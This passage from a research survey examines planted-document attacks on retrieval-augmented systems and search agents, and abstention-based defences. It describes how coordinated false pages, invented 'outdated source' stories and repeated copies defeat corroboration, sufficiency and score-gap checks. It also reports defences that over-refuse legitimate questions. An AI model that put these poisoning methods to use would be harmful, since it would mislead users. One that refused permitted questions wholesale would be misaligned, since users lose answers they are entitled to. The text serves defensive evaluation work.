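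The source warning helped every model more than the fact-check did. But it would be hard to write a useful warning about a comment planted on a respected forum, where the site's reputation is a poor guide to the author. The results also show how models use a finding they already have, which is easier than reaching one through a poisoned search, as Zhu and colleagues' fact-checking agent had to do. All 60 cases were attacks, so a model that rejected every document would have had a perfect score.

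Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built a defence for long answers that checks sources mainly against each other. It treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim and pairs up similar claims from different sources. A small language model then judges whether the claims in each pair support or contradict each other. For the highest-ranked claims, MIRAGE also searches for evidence against them. It gives each claim a score:

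score = log(1 + n) + α × trust in the website + β × retrieval score

where n is the number of claims that support it, and α and β are fixed weights. MIRAGE then removes claims to leave a set with high scores and few contradictions.

The claims that survive filtering must then pass a gate, which requires that the share of contradictions be low enough and that the claims come from enough different websites. If they pass, the model writes its answer from them, with instructions to say so and stop if they are insufficient or conflict. If they fail, the model ignores the retrieved passages and answers from memory, stating its uncertainty. Only the instruction to stop is a form of abstention, because the model still answers when the claims fail the gate.

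The tests used stored web passages and four sets of questions that call for long answers. To pollute the passages, a model rewrote honest ones to include factual errors. The table gives average scores for GPT-4o-mini on a 100-point measure of factual accuracy, and how often the gate allowed the system to use the passages:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Gate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
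| Clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half polluted | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0.0% |

The model scored 75.9 without any retrieval, so MIRAGE's score on fully polluted passages is close to what the model could achieve from memory, as expected when the gate never opens.

Eletter and colleagues also ran TrustRAG and RobustRAG on the polluted passages. With both models they tested, these two older defences scored lower on every question set than the same model did without retrieval. One likely reason for TrustRAG's low scores is that each polluted passage was a light edit of a different honest one, so the false passages would not be expected to form a tight cluster.

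MIRAGE relies on honest sources agreeing and false ones contradicting each other. The test favoured this assumption because the model that polluted the passages rewrote them one at a time, without coordinating the errors. A real attacker can put the same false claim on five pages. If each page contains a claim that the other four support, the first term of the score rises from log 1 (0) to log 5 (about 1.6). Publishing on several websites also helps satisfy the gate's requirement for different sources. That requirement mattered most when all the passages were polluted, where removing it lowered the test score from 78.0 to 57.3. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy.

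### Four designs and one planted document

The way a system reads and combines documents affects its vulnerability even without a dedicated defence. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four designs using GPT-5-mini on 921 questions from Natural Questions. The four designs drew on a fixed collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, with one planted document per question. For every question, an ordinary search without the planted document returned a passage with the right answer among the top ten.

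The plain design retrieves ten passages once and answers. The agentic design can search repeatedly and open documents to read them more closely. In the debate design, called MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer. The recursive design collects all the passages from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to search and compare them.

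| Result | Plain | Agentic | Debate | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without an attack** | | | | |
| Correct answers | 92.0% | 92.4% | 56.6% | 91.5% |
| **With CorruptRAG** | | | | |
| Attack success, as Korn defines it | 83.0% | 45.9% | 51.9% | 27.0% |
| Wrong answers | 72.5% | 29.3% | 1.5% | 29.2% |
| Hedged or gave no answer | 11.0% | 19.2% | 71.6% | 1.7% |

To compare the designs more fairly, Korn calculates the attack success rate only on questions that each system had answered correctly without an attack. This rate ranges from 81.9% for the plain design to 24.4% for the recursive one.

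Searching again helped much more against a simple false statement than against CorruptRAG, which includes a story about outdated sources. On questions the agentic system could normally answer, and where its first search returned the planted document, the simple false statement succeeded in 14.9% of cases and CorruptRAG in 43.8%. Words from CorruptRAG's story, such as "outdated", appeared in 63% of the agentic system's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the plain design's.

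The recursive design may have done well because it reasons better about conflicts, or simply because one planted passage among 2,600 has less influence than one among ten. Korn could not separate these explanations. Neither advantage would help much on a subject where the attacker wrote most of the available pages. The recursive design was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question compared with 6.4 for the plain design.

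The debate system's results depend heavily on how a successful attack is defined. Korn counts an attack as successful if the response conveys the false answer without settling on the right one, so a response that presents both and chooses neither can count. By this definition the attack succeeded on 478 of the 921 questions, but the debate system gave a wrong answer on only 14. Most of the other responses counted as failures therefore declined to choose, which is closer to abstaining than to accepting the false answer. If only wrong answers are counted, the recursive design's advantage over the agentic one also disappears.

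This caution also meant that the debate system gave fewer clear answers. Even without a planted document, it hedged or gave no answer on 41.4% of the questions, although the right answer was available every time. Korn warns that this version differs from the original MADAM-RAG and performs much worse on clean questions, so the figures may reflect the implementation more than debate in general.

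## How a system decides that support is missing

Most of the defences in the previous section still produce an answer when the retrieved pages look unreliable, usually from the model's memory. A system that abstains needs a rule for when to stop. The main proposals use one or more of five tests:

- Entailment: abstain from a claim if no retrieved passage states or implies it.
- Sufficiency: abstain from a question if the passages together do not contain enough to answer it.
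- Conflict: abstain if the sources contradict each other or what the model learned in training.
- Corroboration: abstain from a claim unless several independent sources support it.
- Confidence: abstain if the estimated probability of a right answer is below a chosen threshold.

A system can run the sufficiency test before it writes anything, because that test needs only the question and the passages. The entailment test needs a drafted claim to check.

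### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave the sufficiency test a precise form while working with Google. For a question Q and retrieved text C:

C is sufficient for Q ⟺ some answer A′ is plausible for Q, going by what C contains

"Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place as its answer. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient even when the answer it contains is wrong, because a system in use has no answer key. This makes the test practical, but a planted page can pass it.

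The entailment test checks whether the passages support a given answer. If they do, the context is also sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer.

Contradictory passages count as insufficient under this definition, so a careful sufficiency test also detects some conflicts. But the cheaper rater that Joren and colleagues used for abstention splits the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. If a planted page is in one chunk and the legitimate page that contradicts it is in another, this rater never compares them.

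An attacker might also resolve the contradiction. A context with several plausible answers is still sufficient if it contains the information needed to choose between them. ToxicRAG's invented story about why older sources are out of date appears to supply that information.

On 115 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient 93% of the time. An entailment model reached 83%, even though it was given the reference answer.

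Joren and colleagues then studied models from 2024 on three question sets with fixed contexts. When the context was insufficient, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. However, they answered correctly in 35 to 62% of these cases, so a system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose many right answers. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with a confidence estimate, which increased the proportion of the models' answers that were right by 2 to 10%.

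### A probability and a threshold

In the confidence test, the system estimates the probability p̂ that its answer is right and compares it with a threshold τ:

answer if p̂ ≥ τ, otherwise abstain

Suppose a system faces N questions, gives N₊ right answers and N₋ wrong ones, and abstains on the rest. Then

coverage = (N₊ + N₋) / N

risk on answered questions = N₋ / (N₊ + N₋)

Raising τ lowers coverage. If the estimates are any good, it also lowers risk.

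The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points, the expected value of answering is p̂ − c(1 − p̂). This is positive when

p̂ > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever p̂ is above 0.5. If the harm is four times as large as the good, the threshold rises to 0.8.

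This calculation assumes that the estimates are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 0.8 are right. Planted pages can break that assumption. If they raise p̂ for a false answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the system gives the answer under either threshold.

### Three pages about the Apollo-9

Suppose a user has seen an advertisement for the Apollo-9 and asks whether it tracks sleep accurately. The system retrieves ten pages. Three of them praise the device's sleep tracking, and one attacker wrote all three, each on a different website. The other seven are honest pages about real bracelets and never mention the Apollo-9. The system drafts the answer that the Apollo-9 tracks sleep accurately.

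| Test | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Answers | Three pages state the claim |
| Sufficiency | Answers | The pages contain a plausible answer to the question |
| Conflict | Probably answers | No page contradicts the claim, and the model has no memory of the device |
| Corroboration | Depends on how the system counts | There are three websites but only one author |
| Confidence | Depends on the estimate | Agreement between pages may raise it, and unfamiliarity may lower it |

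Honest reviewers rarely criticise a product they have never heard of, so the conflict test has nothing to detect. The test could work if the user had asked for the best sleep tracker and honest reviewers had named a different one.

Suppose the corroboration test requires at least two independent sources. A system that counts websites finds three and answers, while one that recognises that the three pages share an author finds only one source and abstains. Repeated phrases or the same invented test results might reveal the shared author, but an attacker who expects this check can vary the pages, as Chen and colleagues did in their consensus attack.

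The corroboration test would also reject an honest new product that only its maker has described. Luo and Chen's four-page filter removed most of the real brands in much the same way.

### SABER

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a confidence test called SABER. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who tested MisKnow-Agent.) SABER uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, to estimate the probability that its answer is right. Some other detectors rely on retrieval scores, and many systems just instruct the model to say when it doesn't know.

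The model produces two candidate answers, one from memory and one from the supplied passage. SABER estimates how likely each is to be right in three steps:

1. It records the hidden state after the model has read only the question, which gives some indication of whether the model knows the subject.
2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the passage, then judges whether each is reliable. SABER records the hidden states during these judgments.
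3. Two small predictors turn the recorded states into a probability for the memory answer and another for the passage answer.

If only one probability reaches the threshold, SABER gives the corresponding answer. If both do, it gives the more probable one, and if neither does, it replies "I don't know". The researchers trained the predictors on questions with known answers and left the language model unchanged.

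They compared SABER with prompts that allowed the model to say "I don't know". Models did not always use this option. With a prompt that focused on whether the passage was reliable, Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.2% of the questions and got 53.8% of those answers wrong. The best prompt told the model that the document might be untrustworthy and asked it to weigh the document against its own knowledge:

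| Model | Best prompt, coverage | Best prompt, risk | SABER, coverage | SABER, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 28.8% | 65.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.6% | 38.5% | 58.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 41.9% | 58.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 60.0% | 17.0% |

Three of the four models answered fewer questions with SABER than with the prompt, which accounts for part of SABER's lower risk. The researchers therefore adjusted SABER's threshold until its coverage matched the prompt's. SABER's risk was then 19 to 53% lower in relative terms, with the largest reduction on Llama 3.1 8B, from 28.8% to about 13.5%.

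The five datasets supply one passage per question, and their creators deliberately made many of these passages false, either by changing facts or by writing them to support a wrong answer. But nobody wrote the passages to defeat SABER, and the system didn't have to find them in a search. The predictors were also trained and tested on passages from the same datasets, so they may have learned signs of falsehood that a different attacker would not leave.

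SABER is promising for questions the model can already answer correctly from memory. When Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from memory but wrongly with the passage, SABER kept the right answer in 65 to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. An invented product is harder because the model has no correct answer in memory. The training data contain many questions on which memory was wrong and the passage was right, and a question about the Apollo-9 with a coherent set of pages could resemble those. SABER also needs access to hidden states, which users of a commercial model's public interface normally do not have.

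### CoRM-RAG

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRM-RAG, a system that estimates how strong the evidence is. Its central part, the Evidence Critic, is a small model that scores each retrieved document by how reliably it would lead to the right answer if the user's question contained a mistake.

To create training scores, the researchers had a language model rewrite each question in five ways. Some versions assume something false, such as that Steve Jobs still runs Apple, while others add an irrelevant sentence. A second model then answers every version using the document:

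document score = number of altered questions answered correctly / 5

The Critic learns to predict this score without running the five trials. In use, it scores the top 100 documents. If the best score is below the threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise, it passes only documents above the threshold to the model that writes the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested CoRM-RAG on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which GPT-4o had altered in the same ways. Its accuracy was 52.6% when it had to answer everything, 62.0% when it dropped the least certain fifth, and 78.0% when it answered half. These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them into answers per 100 questions:

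| Per 100 questions | All answered | 80 answered | 50 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 52.6 | 49.6 | 39.0 |
| Wrong answers | 47.4 | 30.4 | 11.0 |

The first 20 abstentions removed 17 wrong answers and 3 right ones, and the next 30 removed about 19 wrong answers and nearly 11 right ones. Both steps are worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but further abstentions help less and less because the remaining answers are more likely to be right.

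An ordinary relevance score did not work nearly as well. When the researchers abstained on the questions with the lowest relevance scores, accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The misleading material in this test was in the user's question and not in a planted document, so the figures of 62.0% and 78.0% do not measure resistance to poisoned pages. The Critic learned which documents can correct a user's mistake, and it might give a high score to a planted page written to sound authoritative.

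### AbstentionBench and later results

Models also differ in how readily they abstain when support really is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight is not stated. Others have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or concern events after the model's training. The models answered without searching.

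The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should. Across 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse in two models, which abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but don't report it in their answers. This finding supports SABER's approach of reading hidden states.

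Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but they doubt it fixes the underlying weakness. Their results also do not directly predict how a model will respond to planted pages, which supply the missing evidence.

### Admitting ignorance and denying existence

When a model can't find something, it may say that it lacks the information or that the thing does not exist. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) distinguished these responses in a test with questions about the game Minecraft. The models searched a fixed copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. The copy contained the answers to 700 questions, while the answers to another 300 were on pages that players wrote later.

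One of the 300 questions is how much protection copper horse armour provides. The game now includes this item, but the old wiki doesn't mention it. Gemma 4 31B responded that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B responded that no such item existed, so it would provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues count only the first response as a correct abstention.

A system reading the old wiki would find neither the Apollo-9 nor copper horse armour in its sources, so it would have no better grounds for denying that the Apollo-9 exists than for denying that copper horse armour does. The first denial would happen to be correct, but it would offer little protection because it would rest only on the name being absent. An attacker could remove that basis by publishing a page about the device.

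Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% after one retrieval of five passages. When the model could request up to two more retrievals, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

More searching can make a system less likely to abstain even when nobody has poisoned the pages. GPT-OSS 120B at first abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further retrieval it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra text from that of the prompt for further rounds, which asked the model to judge whether the context was sufficient. The result is still a concern for search agents, because they routinely collect related pages over several rounds.

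Many of the 27 models are newer than those in AbstentionBench, but neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention after one retrieval. Without retrieval, switching on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. If denials count as abstentions, the findings about reasoning and release date change, while those about retrieval hold.

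Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained this way, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered.

### Caveats, warnings and empty answers

An answer can also include a caveat and still make the claim. AbstentionBench includes responses that communicate uncertainty or caveats in its definition of abstention. The rubric in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a direct answer as a failure to abstain only if it lacks sufficient caveats. Under either definition, "The Apollo-9 is an excellent choice, although I could not verify its test results" might count as abstention. Chen and colleagues would probably count the same sentence as a successful attack, because they treated a recommendation with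 a routine caveat as a recommendation.

The rubric in *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives no credit to an agent that takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards. An agent that bought the Apollo-9 and then mentioned its doubts would fail. The rubric also excludes system errors, since an agent that crashes has not decided to abstain.

### The wording of an earlier claim

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, show how easily the decision to abstain can change. They recorded wrong answers that four open-weights models gave from memory, then asked the same questions again with the wrong answer already in the conversation, either as the model's own confident reply or as a claim that a confident user wanted confirmed.

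In this part of the study, the models could not search. The researchers supplied passages from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and kept them the same for each question while changing only the earlier claim. These are the changes in abstention, compared with no earlier claim, when the passages were on topic but did not contain the right answer:

| Model | Model's own confident reply | User insists |
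|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |

Qwen3.5 also abstained more when the user insisted, by 21.1 points. Nemotron hardly ever abstained under any wording.

Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier claim. When the conversation included a confident statement of its own wrong answer, it adopted that answer on 160 of those questions. A search agent that has already repeated a planted claim might therefore be less likely to abstain when the user asks again, although the wrong answers in this study came from the models' memories and not from poisoned pages.

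The increase in abstention when the user insists is harder to interpret because the user asked for confirmation, so a reply that the claim could not be confirmed counted as abstention. The speaker and the wording also changed together. When the passages did contain the right answer, the insisting user reduced gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%.

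Pagadala and colleagues also gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start of a task and let it search the same collection. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. Those runs would lower coverage just as abstention does, even though the model had the supporting passage throughout.

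## How far abstention lowers the adoption of planted claims

No published study appears to have directly tested how far abstention lowers the adoption of planted claims. Such a test would run one browsing agent on the same poisoned pages with and without the option to abstain, and count the answers that repeat a planted claim and cite the poisoned page for it. In the closest substitute, agents search a fixed copy of Wikipedia and are scored on their answers but not their citations. The rest of the evidence is less direct because it comes from systems that answer from a fixed collection without an agent's repeated searches, or from models that do not search at all.

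### Search agents with permission to abstain

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave search agents 1,114 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers knew which passage states the answer to each question. An agent could search a collection of 21 million passages up to four times and received three passages per search.

In the deletion test, the researchers removed from the collection the passages that state the answer, so the agent should abstain. In the planting test, they kept the true passage and added up to eight paraphrases of a short false claim. They measured adoption as the share of questions on which an agent switches to the planted answer, out of those it answers correctly from the unaltered collection.

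The study tested Search-R1, a released agent trained by reinforcement learning, with its usual prompt and with one that allows it to abstain. It also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. EchoSpec is the study's own training method.

| Agent | Abstains, answer deleted | Adopts claim, one copy | Adopts claim, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, usual prompt | 0.3% | 40.3% | 64.4% |
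| Search-R1, allowed to abstain | 34.7% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen, rewarded for right answers only | 1.4% | 35.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen, also penalised for wrong answers | 32.5% | 45.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, EchoSpec | 37.6% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen, EchoSpec without the penalty | 20.6% | 12.9% | 29.3% |

When allowed to abstain, Search-R1 declined about a third of the questions in the deletion test, up from almost none. In the planting test, it adopted the false claim about as often as before. The small increases in adoption mean little, because the measure covers only the questions that the agent gets right on the unaltered collection, roughly a quarter of the total. Penalising wrong answers during training affected Qwen in the same way.

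In the deletion test, the agent finds no passage that states the answer, but in the planting test, its first results may state an answer several times, and it stops searching. Search-R1 averaged 2.5 searches per question on the unaltered collection and 1.9 with eight false copies planted.

The training result is weak evidence against teaching agents to abstain, because the penalty was small. A right answer earned 1 point if the agent had retrieved the true passage and 0.25 if it had not. A wrong answer cost 0.1, and abstaining on an answerable question earned 0. Of the altered collections used in training, 40% contained copies of a false claim and 15% contained copies of a true one. An agent that found only copies and repeated them would be right about 27% of the time, so its expected reward would be

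0.27 × 0.25 − 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ −0.005

This is almost the same as the reward for abstaining, so the agent had little reason to learn to abstain when it found only copies. It might have learned to with a heavier penalty.

EchoSpec first trains the model on examples in which an agent continues past the copies, looks up the intermediate article and finds the true passage. With eight copies, adoption of the planted claim fell to 28.9%. Leaving out the penalty nearly halved abstention in the deletion test but hardly changed adoption, which suggests that the method lowers adoption mainly by helping the agent find better evidence.

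Abstention may still have helped in the runs where the agent never reached the true passage. When the model that wrote the planted text had also written the false claims used in training, the agent abstained in 30.6% of these runs and adopted the planted claim in 31.9%. When a different model wrote the planted text, abstention fell to 15.2% and adoption rose to 57.0%. An agent trained to abstain on one attacker's writing style may therefore do worse against another's.

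Yang and colleagues also tested MADAM-RAG, the debate system described earlier, which abstained on 76% of the questions even on the unaltered collection. With one planted copy of a claim, it adopted the claim in 7.4% of cases, compared with 41.9% for the same model without a defence. With eight copies, the rates were 48.4% and 58.8%. Frequent abstention gave much less protection against repeated claims, and with eight copies the system answered only 2.8% of all questions correctly.

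### How refusals change the attack success rate

Most studies count a refusal as a failed attack, because the system does not adopt the planted claim. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero.

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. Without abstention, the system adopts the planted claim on 40, answers 50 correctly and gets 10 wrong in some other way. The table compares three ways of abstaining.

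| | Adopted | Right | Otherwise wrong | Declined | Attack success rate | Adopted share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Declines half at random | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Declines mostly false answers | 10 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 10% | 15% |
| Declines mostly right answers | 35 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 35% | 54% |

Declining at random halves the attack success rate, but a user who gets an answer is as likely as before to get the attacker's claim. The selective system withholds 30 of the 40 adopted claims and only 5 of the 50 right answers, which leaves 10 adopted claims among 65 answers.

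In general, let a be the share of adopted answers that the system withholds and b the share of all other answers that it withholds. Abstention lowers the attacker's share of the remaining answers only if

a > b

For the selective system, a is 30/40, or 75%, and b is 5/60, or about 8%. In the last row, a is smaller than b. A confidence test could produce this result if planted pages made false answers look better supported than true ones. The attack success rate would fall from 40% to 35%, but more than half of the remaining answers would come from the attacker.

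Declining at random does have some value, since it keeps 20 false claims from users, but it also withholds 25 right answers. With the scoring used earlier to set a confidence threshold (1 point for a right answer, a loss of c points for a wrong one), the total values are

answering everything: 50 − 50c

declining half at random: 25 − 25c

declining mostly false answers: 45 − 20c

If c is 1, these come to 0, 0 and 25, so only selective abstention helps. If c is 4, they come to −150, −75 and −35, so all three systems do more harm than one that always declines, even though the selective system has a low attack success rate.

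Published scoring rules rarely distinguish a useful answer that avoids the planted claim from an abstention. Chen and colleagues count any answer that never mentions the planted product as no endorsement, whether it recommends a good alternative or nothing at all. Zhu and colleagues tell their judge not to count a report as adopting the claim if it calls the evidence conflicting or recommends caution. Both rules are reasonable for measuring adoption, but neither measures how many useful answers remain. Bi and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for conservative advice when evidence is weak. Agents given this prompt were fooled less often, but this may be partly because they recommended less. The SABER and CoRM-RAG papers report coverage along with risk or accuracy, but not for passages written to defeat those systems.

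These totals also leave out abstention on single claims. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents that read poisoned technical write-ups, describes cases where the agent marked a planted claim as unsupported and continued the task from other sources. Comparing several sources substantially reduced adoption of planted claims when correct documents were available. An agent that can reject a single claim and continue loses less than one that refuses the whole task.

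### A building-regulations assistant

A master's thesis on UK building regulations gives a real example of refusals keeping an attack's success rate low. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves text chunks and builds a graph of the entities and relations in the documents. The fixed collection contained official guidance on matters such as stair widths and guard rail heights, where a wrong value could make a building unsafe.

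The benchmark had 150 questions. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the attack succeeded on 33 questions, or 22%.

The defence had three layers, which the thesis tested in every combination:

- The retrieval layer removes text chunks from any document that is not on an approved list.
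- The graph layer compares relations in the graph with values taken from the official text.
- The generation layer checks whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and withholds the answer if it cannot confirm this.

These are the results on poisoned questions:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Questions answered | Right answers, all questions | Right answers, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
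| Retrieval layer only | 2.3% | 100% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| All three layers | 0.0% | 20% | 16.7% | about 83% |

The full defence did best on attack success rate alone, because its answers no longer contained the attacker's values. But it refused four-fifths of the questions, and the answers it did give still contained other errors and were no more accurate than those from the retrieval layer alone. The extra layers withheld right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones.

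The generation layer caused most of the refusals. Every configuration that included it refused 69 to 80% of poisoned questions, and adding it lowered accuracy on the clean collection by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, its checker never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that it could not confirm one, so it was not detecting false values. A better checker might even accept more of them, because a planted passage that states the attacker's value does support an answer that repeats it.

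The retrieval layer worked without judging whether any document was true, because official guidance can be listed in advance. That is impossible for the open web. Even for official guidance, the list did not cover every route to the model. When a genuine amendment was left off the list in the experiment, its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 measurable cases through descriptions in the graph, a route that planted text had also used.

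The scoring rule also missed some of the attacker's influence. In a separate attack, the planted documents described invented amendments to the regulations. All 18 answers repeated the amendments, but many still counted as correct because they contained the right value. The attack success rate therefore left out answers that could lead a user to believe in a legal change that never happened.

He's figures come from one system, one model and one country's regulations, so the balance between refusals and errors could differ elsewhere. Still, the example shows why an attack success rate should be reported with a coverage figure.

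### Four answers to each question

A defence can also cause failures that did not occur without it. To find them, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, developed a protocol called Aligned RAG Evaluation. For every question, it records four answers:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| Poisoned passages | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |

The question, the attacker's chosen answer and the model stay the same throughout. An answer is positive if it meets the study's criterion for attack success. On poisoned passages, a defence prevents a success when it changes a positive answer to a negative one, and introduces a success when it does the reverse. The net reduction is

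N = share prevented − share introduced

The researchers also measure H, the increase in positive answers that the defence causes on clean passages. Adding N and H gives the amount by which the defence shrinks the difference between poisoned and clean results. This sum can be misleading because a defence can shrink the difference just by making the clean results worse. In one test, an adapted version of TrustRAG left positive answers on poisoned passages at 60 out of 100, so N was 0, but raised positive answers on clean passages from 17 to 29, so H was 12 points.

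The main experiments used PoisonedRAG's planted passages with 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages from a fixed collection, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers.

### Detectors that trigger abstention

Dahal and Xiong tested six detectors that examine the retrieved passages before the model answers. If a detector's score passes a threshold, the system abstains. They set each threshold to reject about 1% of clean questions.

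The two best detectors looked for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. One measured the gap between scores, and the other measured their spread. The table shows how many successful attacks each stopped. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen text.

| Detector | HotpotQA, one planted passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
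|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

A single planted passage written to match the question tends to score much higher than the honest passages around it. On HotpotQA, five planted passages filled all five places, leaving no honest passages to contrast with them. Even when the threshold was loosened to a level meant to reject 20% of clean questions, no detector stopped more than 4 of the 96 attacks.

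The failure also occurred with another model, Mistral 7B. On HotpotQA, the gap detector stopped 78 of 80 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 100 that used five.

This is the best result for abstention against one planted passage in any of these studies, but coverage probably fell sharply under attack. The two detectors distinguished attacked HotpotQA questions from clean ones almost perfectly, so they would have made the system abstain on most attacked questions, including those on which the model would have resisted the attack. That may be acceptable if attacks are rare.

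It is unclear how well the method would transfer to a browsing agent. An agent that receives only titles, addresses and snippets lacks the retrieval scores these detectors need.

### Mentions, endorsements and a caution prompt

The other three defences in the study let the model write an answer. They were a keyword method adapted from RobustRAG, the adapted TrustRAG, and a prompt that told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Dahal and Xiong scored the same answers in two ways. String matching counts any answer that contains the attacker's text, while a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, counts only answers that endorse it. These are the counts out of 100 with one planted passage:

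| Defence | HotpotQA, text appears | HotpotQA, judged endorsement | Natural Questions, text appears | Natural Questions, judged endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Caution prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG was the best defence on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions when measured by judged endorsement. Under string matching, it had no net effect on HotpotQA and did slightly worse than the keyword method on Natural Questions. The researchers read the 40 HotpotQA answer pairs in which TrustRAG had changed the string-matching result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks it appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 new failures it appeared to cause. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the attacker's text while questioning or rejecting it.

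The caution prompt made the model more likely to endorse the planted answer, raising the rate on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%. Luo and Chen also found that a warning made fake brands appear more often in some models' answers, but their count may have included answers that named a brand to reject it. That cannot explain the increase here, because the judge was asked to count only endorsements. The increase did not occur in every setting. With five planted passages, the prompt made almost no difference on HotpotQA (77% without it and 76% with it), and Bi and colleagues found that a more detailed caution prompt generally helped newer models that could search for further evidence.

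TrustRAG's low endorsement rate could come from better answers, abstention or vague replies. Dahal and Xiong tried to find out which by testing 200 clean questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was right on 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of those from Natural Questions, compared with 80 and 66 without a defence. The experiment therefore does not establish how much usefulness TrustRAG preserves.

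### One planted passage is usually enough

Dahal and Xiong tested whether several planted passages have to work together by giving the model one planted passage at a time from each successful attack. At least one passage was enough on its own to make the model reproduce the attacker's text in 57 of 60 cases on HotpotQA when the attacker had planted one passage per question, and in all 96 cases when the attacker had planted five. The figures for Natural Questions were 60 of 64 and 91 of 92. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave similar results on HotpotQA.

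The extra passages therefore seem to matter mostly because they push out honest ones. They also remove the contrast that the detectors rely on. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that once their search agents had retrieved the true passage, eight false copies misled them about as often as one did. The copies did harm by keeping that passage out of the results. An abstention rule that uses only the retrieved passages has trouble with this, because the passages the attacker has displaced are not among them.

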